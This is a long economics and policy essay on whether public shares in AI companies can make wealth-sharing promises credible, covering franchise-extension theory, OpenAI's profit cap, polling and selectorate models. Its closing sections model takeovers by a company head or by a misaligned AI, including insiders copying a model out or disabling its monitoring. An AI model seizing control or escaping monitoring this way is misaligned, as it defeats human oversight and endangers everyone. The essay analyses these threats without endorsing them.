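Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote rather than money. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. The poor can always overthrow the elite, but a revolution destroys part of the country's wealth, so it is worth attempting only in some years. In such a year, the elite can tax itself and share the proceeds, or it can extend the vote and let the majority set taxes from then on. If the elite keeps power, it stops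 sharing as soon as the danger passes.

Suppose each poor person earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax would raise this to 20. A revolution would give each of them 15 a year. The threat of revolution returns in one year out of ten on average, and people value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. If the elite keeps power and pays only when revolution threatens, its promise is worth the same to the poor as 11.9 every year. This is less than the 15 they would get from a revolution, so they revolt. The vote is worth 20 a year, so they accept it. The elite would prefer to keep power and promise to go on paying, but the poor would not believe that promise.

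If the threat returned in more than about 44% of years, the elite could keep the peace without giving up power, because everyone would expect that it would soon have to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without real democracy while Britain and France extended the vote. In a version where the poor could punish broken promises, the elite could keep power even if threats were somewhat less frequent, but its promises were still not believable if threats were rare.

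The British record fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first major electoral reform in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded a second reform, which enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of the rise. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and pressure from the middle class also played a part.

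The vote is a firmer guarantee than a promise of money, but elites can take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, note that many military coups in Latin America specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

An elite can also avoid the problem by handing over enough at once. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains that the problem arises when the elite has to spread its payments over several periods and the threat might fade before it finishes paying. Under pressure from communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Families that owned their land no longer needed the government to keep paying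 them. South Korea and Taiwan didn't become democracies until much later, but both stayed relatively equal.

### When citizens lose their leverage

Americans already have the vote, so they start in a stronger position than the British poor of 1831, but votes are only part of their leverage. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they need them. Workers pay taxes and can leave an employer who treats them badly, and no government can run an economy or an army without people. If AI does all of this work, strikes put no pressure on anyone, and a government gains no revenue by educating people whose labour is worth nothing.

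Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that depend on income from oil or minerals. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman's government expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

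The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to help after AGI. AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it began, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat it. A ruler who had made concessions earlier could then withdraw them. In the numerical example, if everyone knew that the threat would never return, the elite's promise would be worth only one year's payment.

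Norway is the hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and Britain, but Norway is a weak test of life after AGI because oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue and the country still needs its people to work.

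Trammell and Ho of Epoch AI think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including old, disabled and destitute people. Taxpayers also make one another contribute. If a rich man cheats on his taxes, the others fund the courts that pursue him, and each of them keeps paying because he would be pursued too if he stopped. Robot owners could in principle sustain payments to everyone else in the same way.

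The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have a personal reason to support pensions. People who owned the robots would not expect to become poor. Destitute people are a closer parallel, and governments usually treat them less generously than pensioners. Trammell and Ho also recognise that an arrangement that depends on the wealthy continuing to cooperate could collapse after a shock or if the wealthy renegotiated it among themselves.

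Great wealth would make the promise easier to keep, since a small percentage of a much larger economy could support everyone. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural stopping point. A country that taxed its AI firms to pay a generous income might fall behind one that reinvested the money. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions can resist these incentives for a long time. This matters for the personal race because someone worried about the next ten years may not need the promise to last for centuries.

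### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and replaced it before the company had earned any profit to share. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit but needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could sell stakes to investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. The nonprofit would own everything above the caps and control the company.

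TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI expected to reach such sums if it succeeded, and said it would then create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and employees. But it reserved the right to change the details: "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, contrary to the common belief that all investors had the same limit, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". By 2023 OpenAI had changed the rules so that the original cap would rise over time. An outsider could not have worked out how much the nonprofit would eventually receive from what OpenAI had published.

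Then the company became valuable enough for the caps to matter. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, a stake bought then would have grown a hundredfold, before dilution from new shares, by the spring of 2025, when the company was worth $300 billion. By then OpenAI was trying to restructure. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the proposals for more than a year.

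On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a revised plan that turned the business into a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares, with the right to more if the company's value reached a certain level. Microsoft held about 27%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and presented the change as a simplification that gave the foundation "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

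The foundation gave up a claim on extreme profits in exchange for a share of ordinary ones. OpenAI has not published the total of the old caps, but suppose they had allowed investors and employees to take $1 trillion. If OpenAI returned $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $312 billion. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, while the stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse if AGI makes OpenAI a large part of the world economy, the outcome that people in the personal race fear missing.

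Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The attorneys general tried to strengthen that control. Jennings obtained a promise that the nonprofit would keep the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee could stop a product from being released. OpenAI also had a year to give the nonprofit at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out that state's conditions in a signed agreement.

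By late 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had owned the new shares for only two months. OpenAI is still private. Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman postponed the planned share listing in September because he wanted to put safety first.

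When OpenAI took back the cap it had promised, the public got something valuable in exchange, though no individual has a claim on it and the foundation decides who benefits. The attorneys general could bargain over the terms because they supervise charities, but the people the cap was supposed to benefit had no comparable power. Anyone who relied on the cap in 2019 now has reason to ask who can change the next promise and who can object.

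### Making a promise harder to break

Transferring shares now is the closest equivalent to the Korean land reform. A government can cancel a future dividend by not paying it, but to take back shares that people already own, it would have to confiscate them. Citizens who already own shares also don't have to rely on a court to act in time, as they might if a firm tried to escape a Windfall Clause shortly before its profits arrived.

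The companies could still make the shares worth less. If citizens owned 10% of a company and it doubled its share count by issuing new shares to insiders, the citizens would own 5%. It could also sell its best AI cheaply to another company that the same insiders owned. Company law gives minority shareholders some protection against both, and the Sanders bill would require a company to issue matching shares to the public whenever it issued new ones. Citizens would be safest holding the same kind of shares as large investors, because those investors would then fight anything that cheated both groups.

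Constitutional protection works best for a fund's capital. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its oil fund but not the yearly dividend, which fell by more than two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. A stronger clause could set the dividend by formula. Adding one to the U.S. Constitution would require the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Such an amendment would be very hard to repeal, but also very hard to pass before AGI. Alaskans may have learned to trust their dividend more from receiving one every year since 1982 than from the wording of the law.

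A deal between a company and the president would be much weaker. An analyst quoted by Fortune thought the Trump administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold donated shares, or would have to place them in a body connected to the government. Without a law specifying what the shares were for, a later administration could sell them and spend the money on something else.

Independent trustees would take the decision away from both politicians and companies. They would help only if they were willing to oppose whoever appointed them, a willingness Weissman found missing at OpenAI. Naming the trust's beneficiaries would also help, because a person with a right to a particular payment can sue the trustees for it, whereas someone who only hopes a foundation will spend its money well usually cannot.

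Votes let citizens respond to threats that the drafters of the rules did not foresee. This was the advantage of extending the franchise in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where the majority could set a new tax every year. Citizens who held votes in AI companies could replace directors who tried to cheat them. But if a state fund cast the votes for them, a party that captured the government would control those votes too. And votes of either kind work only while company managers, officials and soldiers obey the result. If AI did the work of all three, much would depend on whose instructions it followed. Trammell and Ho's shut-off switches address this by giving citizens physical control of some of the machines, but they carry considerable risk.

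The remaining protection is to have many owners who would lose if anyone broke the rule. Universal payments have an advantage here over payments to the poor, because even comfortable people would object to losing them. Owners would have the most influence before AGI, while governments still needed their taxes and companies still needed their work. Afterwards, owning shares might give them no more leverage than having a vote, even if a hundred million of them objected.

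These protections guard against different dangers, so they work better together. The most believable promise would probably be ordinary voting shares that people already held in their own names, protected by a law that a simple majority could not change. It would also be among the hardest to enact, since companies and politicians would have to give up control now instead of promising to do so later.

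### What 69% of Americans supported

In the survey that Schena cites, 69% of American respondents supported taking half of AI companies' stock for the public. The polling firm Verasight designed and published the survey itself. It questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, just as Sanders was introducing his bill, and the press reported the result in July.

According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the 69% comes from 849 people, half of the sample. Verasight told them that an unnamed senator had proposed a law that would make AI companies give 50% of their shares to a publicly owned fund. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favour. With samples this small, the five-point difference could be chance.

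Much of the support was mild. Among respondents who were not shown Sanders's name, 21% were strongly in favour and 48% were somewhat in favour. The question did not mention the size of any payment, the effect on investment or the possibility that courts would strike the law down. Stanciuc notes in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) that the wording of such a question can affect the answers. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer when Sanders was not named, and that 48% of Republicans supported it when he was.

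The same survey found little trust in AI companies. 9% of respondents thought the main purpose of the regulations these companies had proposed was to protect the public, while 43% thought it was to benefit the companies. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether an AI model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% didn't know enough to say. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) makes this sound like a change, but a single survey cannot show one.

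These questions concerned safety and regulation. Verasight did not ask whether people expected a public fund to exist in 2040 or to pay them anything. Someone might support the transfer because she distrusts AI companies, and still doubt that Congress would leave the fund alone. Even if 69% of people wanted the fund, they might on average see only a 20% chance that it would ever support them, and that estimate, rather than their support for the fund, would affect the race.

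Lasting support would make the promise safer, since politicians rarely cancel a payment that most voters want. It helps that supporters of both parties back this one. But when respondents judged the proposal, it had cost them nothing and few had heard opponents attack it. A better test would be to ask people how likely they think they are to receive a given payment after AGI, and whether they would turn down a job or save differently because of it.

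### If property rights do not survive

These protections all assume that somebody will enforce the law. Simon Lermen's objection to the racers also applies to citizens' shares. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only because someone with enough power upholds them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. If the head of an AI company had a superintelligent system loyal to him alone, he would be unlikely to resign just because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. A fund with half the votes would be in the same position as that board.

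Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that such a coup would be hard to carry out. The company head would have to get rid of the safety researchers who might object, replace them with people who were both disloyal to the public and extremely competent, and retrain every important model without anyone alerting the government. His company would also need a lead large enough to defeat all its rivals combined. If he failed, existing property claims might survive because rich people and officials would have an interest in keeping them and nobody would have time to design a replacement. Another participant answered that the whole company might turn on the outside world, which would require much less internal secrecy.

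Neither side can reliably estimate this, but the doubt affects the racer as much as the citizen. If the woman in the example sees a 50% chance that nobody's property will survive AGI, her gain from racing without a floor falls by half, from 0.35 to 0.17, because in that case she ends up with the same whether she raced or not. A floor exactly as safe as her winnings lowers the gain further, to about 0.06, so the share still removes two-thirds of her reason to race for wealth.

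So it matters to her whether the citizen's share would survive whenever the racer's fortune did. A cash payment would not meet this condition if politicians could cancel it while leaving private shares alone. Shares of the same kind as the founders hold come much closer, because a government or company could hardly declare them worthless without threatening the founders' own.

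## Would a share stop people backing whoever controls AI?

Shares as secure as the founders' own can weaken people's motive to race for wealth. They may do much less to stop people backing whoever seems likely to control AI, because the winner could later decide whose shares to honor.

Suppose the head of a leading AI company is using its systems to take over a government. A ministry official can help him by approving his requests without asking questions, or she can do her job properly and stay out of it. Thousands of other officials face the same choice, so her help alone will not decide whether he succeeds.

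### One official's choice

The controller wins with probability *p*, whether or not any one person backs him. If he wins, each backer receives *r* and everyone else receives *f*. If he loses, the law survives and everyone keeps a citizen's share worth *s*, but backers suffer a penalty *c*, such as a fine or a ruined career.

If she backs him, she can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)(*s* − *c*). If she stays out, she can expect *pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Backing therefore pays when

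*p*(*r* − *f*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

The share doesn't affect whether a person is better off backing the controller or refusing him. If he loses, she keeps it whichever side she took, and if he wins, she gets only what he allows. So the government could make the share ten times larger without giving her any reason to refuse him.

Suppose, for illustration only, that *p* is 0.6, *r* is 100, *f* is 10, *c* is 20 and *s* is 50. Backing him brings an expected gain of 0.6 × (100 − 10) = 54 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so she helps him.

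A share can change her choice only if the winner has to honor it, which raises *f*, or if backers can lose it, which raises *c*. For example, the winner might have to pay everyone at least 80, or backers might lose their share of 50 on top of the penalty of 20 if the person they backed fails.

| Arrangement | Expected gain from backing | Expected loss | Does she back him? | Chance of winning above which backing pays |
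|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary share | 54 | 8 | Yes | 18% |
| The share binds the winner (*f* = 80) | 12 | 8 | Yes | 50% |
| Backers forfeit the share (*c* = 70) | 54 | 28 | Yes | 44% |
| Both | 12 | 28 | No | 78% |

A binding rule and forfeiture reverse her choice only when combined. A binding rule alone would have to guarantee everyone about 87, and forfeiture alone would need a share worth more than 115. Even with both, she would back a controller who looked almost certain to win, so the arrangement has to work while the outcome is still in doubt.

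Forfeiture is much easier to enforce than a limit on the controller. Backers lose their shares only if he fails, when the courts still work. A limit on him has to hold after he has won, when he may control the courts and the company registers. Shares in citizens' own names, constitutional clauses and the other commitment devices would help only if his victory were incomplete, for example if he dominated the economy but still needed judges and soldiers to obey him.

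But forfeiture makes everyone's share less secure. Somebody has to decide who counts as a backer, and a government with this power could use it against its opponents. A controller who was gaining power could threaten officials with the same rule. Congress could require a criminal conviction first, though many backers would then keep their shares. With the winner bound to pay 80, the official would still refuse as long as she thought there was more than a one-in-five chance of losing her share.

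The share cancels out exactly only for someone with linear utility. With logarithmic utility, a bound winner would be enough to make the official refuse, because losing 20 out of 50 would hurt her more than getting 100 instead of 80 would please her. But if the share were worth 200, she would help him again, because the penalty would hurt her much less. A larger share can therefore make people bolder, just as a guaranteed minimum can make someone more willing to gamble her savings.

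### When many people refuse together

The officials might be able to stop the controller together, even though none of them can alone. Suppose his chance of winning is 10% if nobody backs him and 90% if everyone does. If they all back him, he does not have enough to give each of them 100, so each receives only 40. The other numbers stay the same, with an ordinary share of 50.

Each can expect 46 if everyone refuses and 39 if everyone backs him, so they would all do better by refusing. If the others refuse, no one gains by backing him alone, since a lone backer can expect only 37. But if the others all back him, a lone refuser can expect just 14. The official will therefore do whatever she thinks the others will do. If his chances and the size of the rewards change steadily with the number of backers, she joins him once she expects more than about an eighth of the others to do so.

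The size of the share matters when people act together, although it did not affect her choice when she acted alone. If the share were worth 20 instead of 50, each person could expect 36 if everyone backed the controller and only 19 if everyone refused. In this example, a share worth more than about 41 gives people a common interest in stopping him.

Binding the winner can remove that common interest. If he has to pay everyone 80, and their shares would be worth only 50 without him, ordinary citizens are better off when he wins. They have little reason to join him, but no financial reason to resist him. If he only had to respect the existing share, so that *f* was 50, people would lose nothing by resisting. But at the original 60% chance, the official would still narrowly back him, even if she risked forfeiting her own share.

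Some historical evidence suggests that shareholders will defend a common interest. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) cites Jha's earlier research on the English Revolution, which examined whether owning shares made people more likely to support Parliament's supremacy over the king. The paper also says that new financial assets seem to have reduced social conflict in revolutionary England, the United States and Japan. But Parliament was already an organised body that could raise taxes and an army. A hundred million citizens with small holdings would need some way to see that others were also refusing to back whoever controls AI, such as a union, a professional association or a public vote of shareholders.

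### Why private rewards buy loyalty

A controller who fears a general refusal can concentrate his rewards on the people whose help he needs instead of trying to win over everyone. This idea is the basis of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the group within it whose support he needs to stay in power. He can spend money on public goods, such as safe roads, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for the coalition, such as jobs, contracts and bribes. Private rewards are the cheaper way to keep the support of a small coalition, but if the coalition contains half the voters, each reward would be tiny, so public goods become a better use of the money.

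Coalition members stay loyal because they might not belong to the next leader's coalition. Suppose a leader needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000, and each supporter receives 90 units more than an outsider. Someone who helps a rival take over has about a 1% chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, so they expect to lose about 89 units. If the leader needed 50,000 supporters, that person's chance would be 50% and their expected loss would be 45 units.

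A citizen's dividend resembles a public good in this theory. A coalition member receives it under either leader, so it doesn't affect her loyalty. It could still weaken the coalition by using up money that would otherwise go to supporters. But if a compulsory dividend cut the ministry official's extra reward from 90 to 45, her expected gain of 27 from backing the controller would still exceed her expected loss of 8.

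Advanced AI could make the winning coalition much smaller. If AI replaced soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, a ruler might need only the few people who could switch it off or change its instructions, and he could afford to make each of them enormously rich. Eventually he might need nobody, and his supporters would have no way to make him pay them.

Bandwagoners may therefore be fooling themselves. In the first example, the official might think the controller could treat her like everyone else once he has won. She should still back him if she sees more than about a 15% chance that he will reward her. If he is bound to give everyone 80, that chance must be at least two-thirds. A believable limit on the winner would make people think harder about whether he will keep his promises to his supporters.

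### Fifty dollars of shares and an election

Owning something can change what people think as well as what they stand to gain or lose. Citizens with AI shares might come to favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. In two experiments, researchers gave shares to randomly chosen people and tracked their political views.

Jha and Shayo studied 1,345 Jewish voters in Israel before the election of March 2015. They assigned 1,036 of them to receive either shares or a voucher to invest, worth about $50 or $100, and used the other 309 as a comparison group. Most of the assets were Israeli or Palestinian. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell a tenth of their holdings each week, and lost that tenth if they made no decision. Jha and Shayo asked the political questions in separate surveys that seemed unrelated. When they asked participants what the study was about, only one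 mentioned the election.

Among people assigned to invest, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8% of the comparison group. Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of the talks, received votes from 31.2% of those assigned to invest and 35.8% of the comparison group. After adjusting for previous votes and other characteristics, the left-wing vote was still about six percentage points higher in the investment group. The right-wing vote was a little over four points lower, though this difference was less certain statistically. In a survey of 943 participants a year later, those in the investment group were still 4.9 points more likely to say they would vote left.

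Trading seems to have changed people's votes by making them think about what the conflict was costing the country, rather than by giving them investments to protect. Peace talks do tend to raise share prices in the region, but Jha and Shayo cashed out about a third of the investors just before the election, and these people's votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held assets. A $50 portfolio had almost the same effect as a $100 one. Investors also read more financial news, and they expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy but not for their own finances.

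Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo ran a similar experiment in England to test how markets affect people's values, described in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, about 2,700 adults took part, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. The researchers randomly chose 1,560 to receive £50 to invest over six weeks. Some participants traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, while others traded with pretend money or bought assets tied to the results of American sports teams. An early draft of the paper, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017), gives the size of the comparison group, which did not invest, as 520.

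People who traded shares with real money moved to the right on questions about fairness, inequality and luck, by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Trading with pretend money had no detectable effect, and the effect of trading sports assets was too small to distinguish from chance. How well people's investments had performed made little difference.

The shareholders also became less supportive of market regulation and taxes on investment. Their support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, an increase of almost a third. Their views on spending for unemployed people did not change. VoxEU reports that the shift in values largely persisted a year later.

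If AI shares had the same effect, citizens might become less willing to tax or regulate AI companies but remain just as willing to help people who lost their jobs. Neither experiment tested anything closer to bandwagoning, such as whether people favoured the particular company they owned shares in or would accept its chief executive seizing power. Participants also had to make a decision every week, whereas someone whose inalienable share sat in a government account might never look at it.

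The Israeli result even suggests that ownership could turn people against whoever controls AI. Participants who disliked risk became more supportive of peace concessions, apparently because they saw continued conflict as an economic danger. A coup by an AI company would endanger most other companies, so citizens with shares in the whole market would have good reason to oppose it, though citizens with shares only in that company might not.

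### Cheap shares before an election

Governments have sometimes distributed shares to change how people vote. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models how this could work. In its model, a right-wing government is selling state companies, and voters in the middle of the income distribution would normally support a left-wing opposition that promises to redistribute wealth. But if these voters own enough shares, they will lose more from the opposition's policies than they gain, so they will vote for the right.

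Suppose redistribution would give a middle-income voter 10 but cut share prices by 20%. She votes against it if she owns shares worth more than 50. If society were more unequal and she stood to gain 20, she would vote against it only if her shares were worth more than 100.

She might not buy that many at the market price, so the government sells them cheaply and limits how many each person can have so that rich investors don't take them all. In extreme cases, it gives them away. Biais and Perotti's *Machiavellian Underpricing*, a 1998 working paper, explains another advantage of free shares. If each voter expects the others not to buy, she also expects the left to win and the shares to fall, so she doesn't buy either. Giving everybody shares breaks this cycle. The strategy fails when inequality is extreme, or when the government has to give so much to insiders that too little remains for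 voters.

The same reasoning applies to AI shares, whatever the motives of those who distribute them. At the values used earlier, each American's part of a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $475. A safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost her $48, which is unlikely to change her vote. Under the Sanders fund, the same rule would cost her $2,060, or $20,600 if AI shares had risen tenfold. A share large enough to calm the personal race would also give voters a financial reason to oppose rules that slow AI down.

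They might support such a rule if they thought it prevented a disaster, since a disaster would make their shares worthless. Support for taxes on the largest AI fortunes would be harder to win. Holding the same kind of shares as the founders protects citizens, but it also gives them a reason to defend the founders' wealth. A cash dividend would create less sympathy with the owners, though people who depended on it would still want AI companies to do well.

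The strategy of winning votes with shares fails under extreme inequality, which is what people in the personal race expect. If a few owners held nearly everything, a voter would gain so much from redistribution that a modest block of shares could not win her support. In Biais and Perotti's model, voters can still remove a government that displeases them, but a controller of AI who did not need votes would have no reason to give people shares.

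### A state that owns what it regulates

A government that held AI shares would have the same conflict of interest as its citizens, and would also write the rules. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of a company the state partly owned. Officials who buy AI systems might favour that company over its competitors. A president could also use the shares to make political demands. Huddleston and DeHaven say the government has already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to change its product for the Pentagon. The government could have made the same demand as a large shareholder.

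Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company, argues in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026) that part-ownership would mostly help the biggest firms. He says they already have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape rules in their favour, and would find it even easier to shut out smaller rivals if the government shared their profits. He regards OpenAI's reported offer of a stake as a warning sign. Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that a stake would show investors that the government was on Sam Altman's side and would make sure he got contracts. Investors would then have a reason to back OpenAI because they expected the state to back it, which is bandwagoning on a larger scale.

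Intel may be an early example. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post from July 2026, says the Trump administration became a supporter of the chipmaker after acquiring about 10% of it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. We can't tell from one company whether the government's support raised the share price, or whether the government would have supported Intel without owning a stake.

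Governments do sometimes regulate industries that bring them money. The same blog post notes that Britain promoted electric cars despite collecting a lot of tax on fuel, and that governments restrict cigarettes despite taxing them. The United States already takes roughly 14.5% of corporate profits in tax. If a rule reduced an AI company's profits, a 5% stake would increase the government's loss by less than a third, while a 50% stake would roughly quadruple it.

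A government with shares in only one AI company has a reason to protect it from the others, whereas a government that taxes them all at the same rate doesn't much care which of them wins. Bloomberg's remedy is to fix the tax code if AI companies pay too little. A fund with equal stakes in all existing AI companies would avoid favouritism among them, but the government would still be tempted to protect them from newcomers.

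scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, offers a reason to expect more trouble with AI than with earlier public stakes. When a state owns a bank or an oil field, it wants the business to be healthy both as its owner and as its regulator. The American government also made most of the bank shares it bought after the 2008 crisis temporary and non-voting. AI safety rules, by contrast, may require a healthy company to delay its best product. The contrast is too neat, since a bank can be very profitable while taking risks that its regulator should stop, and an oil company can save money by neglecting safety. But a rule that held back every new AI model for a year would cost an owner far more than most bank regulations do.

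S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, accepts the danger but would still allow small public stakes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes several safeguards:

- A separate fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would control it.
- The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial job.
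- Independent regulators and courts would enforce the same safety, liability and competition rules against every company.
- The government would not promise to rescue a failing company or give it contracts to keep it alive.

These rules would stop a minister from trading a lenient inspection for a higher share price, but they wouldn't stop legislators from weakening the regulator because voters liked their dividends. They would also take away the votes that Senator Sanders wants the public to use against dangerous decisions, so a passive fund couldn't help remove a chief executive who was trying to seize power.

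Wilkins and Tucker see public equity as a question of democracy, and ask whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public life. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg goes further. She objects that wealth funds and basic capital funds leave concentrated power unchecked and most people dependent on modest payments from above. She would give people affected by AI a role in governing the assets. In her example, driverless taxi companies would pay part of their fares into a trust governed by displaced drivers. The trust would divide the money among current income, shares in the taxi companies and a broader set of investments.

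Dividing control among many such trusts would make it harder for one government or company head to capture all the votes. It might also suit people who back whoever controls AI because they want influence and protection, which a cheque does not provide. But drivers who owned part of a taxi company would still profit if it avoided a costly safety rule, so independent regulators would be necessary whoever held the shares.

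These conflicts also affect the ministry official's decision, because a state with a large stake in the controller's company might be slow to stop him. Suppose this raised his chance of winning from 60% to 75%, and the state no longer imposed any penalty beyond forfeiture. Even if the winner had to pay everyone 80, her expected gain from backing him would be 15 and her expected loss 12.5, so the public's stake in the company would have helped persuade her to support a takeover by it.

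### If the winner is a misaligned AI

A human controller might keep a promise because he still needs some helpers, cares about his family's reputation or fears that other people will remove him. None of these reasons would necessarily apply to a misaligned AI that had taken control. If its goals left room for human welfare, it might provide for everyone, whether or not they owned shares. No human fund could force it to pay a dividend, and no human court could hold it to a promise, so a citizen's share could not raise *f*.

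The same is true of any reward it offered to people who helped it. Once it no longer needed human help, it would have little use for people's trust, so wanting to be trusted later would give it little reason to spare its backers or keep its word to them. If backers and everyone else would be treated the same, *r* equals *f*, and backing it can only leave a person worse off.

A frightened person might act on a small chance that this is wrong. Suppose an engineer expects to die if the AI wins, so that *f* is 0, and values survival with a generous reward at 100. With a 60% chance of an AI victory and a penalty of 20 if it fails, she should help it if she thinks the chance that it will reward her is above about 13%. If she would also forfeit a share worth 50, that threshold rises to about 47%. Forfeiture still works because people would impose it only if the AI lost, when human courts would still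 be in charge.

The engineer may also have more influence over the outcome than the ministry official, because one person who copied a model out of a secure building or disabled its monitoring might make a takeover much more likely. The size of her share would then no longer cancel out of her decision. Suppose her help would raise the AI's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. With an ordinary share of 50, she should help if she sees more than a 38% chance of a reward. With a share of 100, she would need to see a 63% chance, because she would have more to lose. But the people able to do this mostly work at AI companies, and their company shares are usually worth far more than any citizen's share now on offer.
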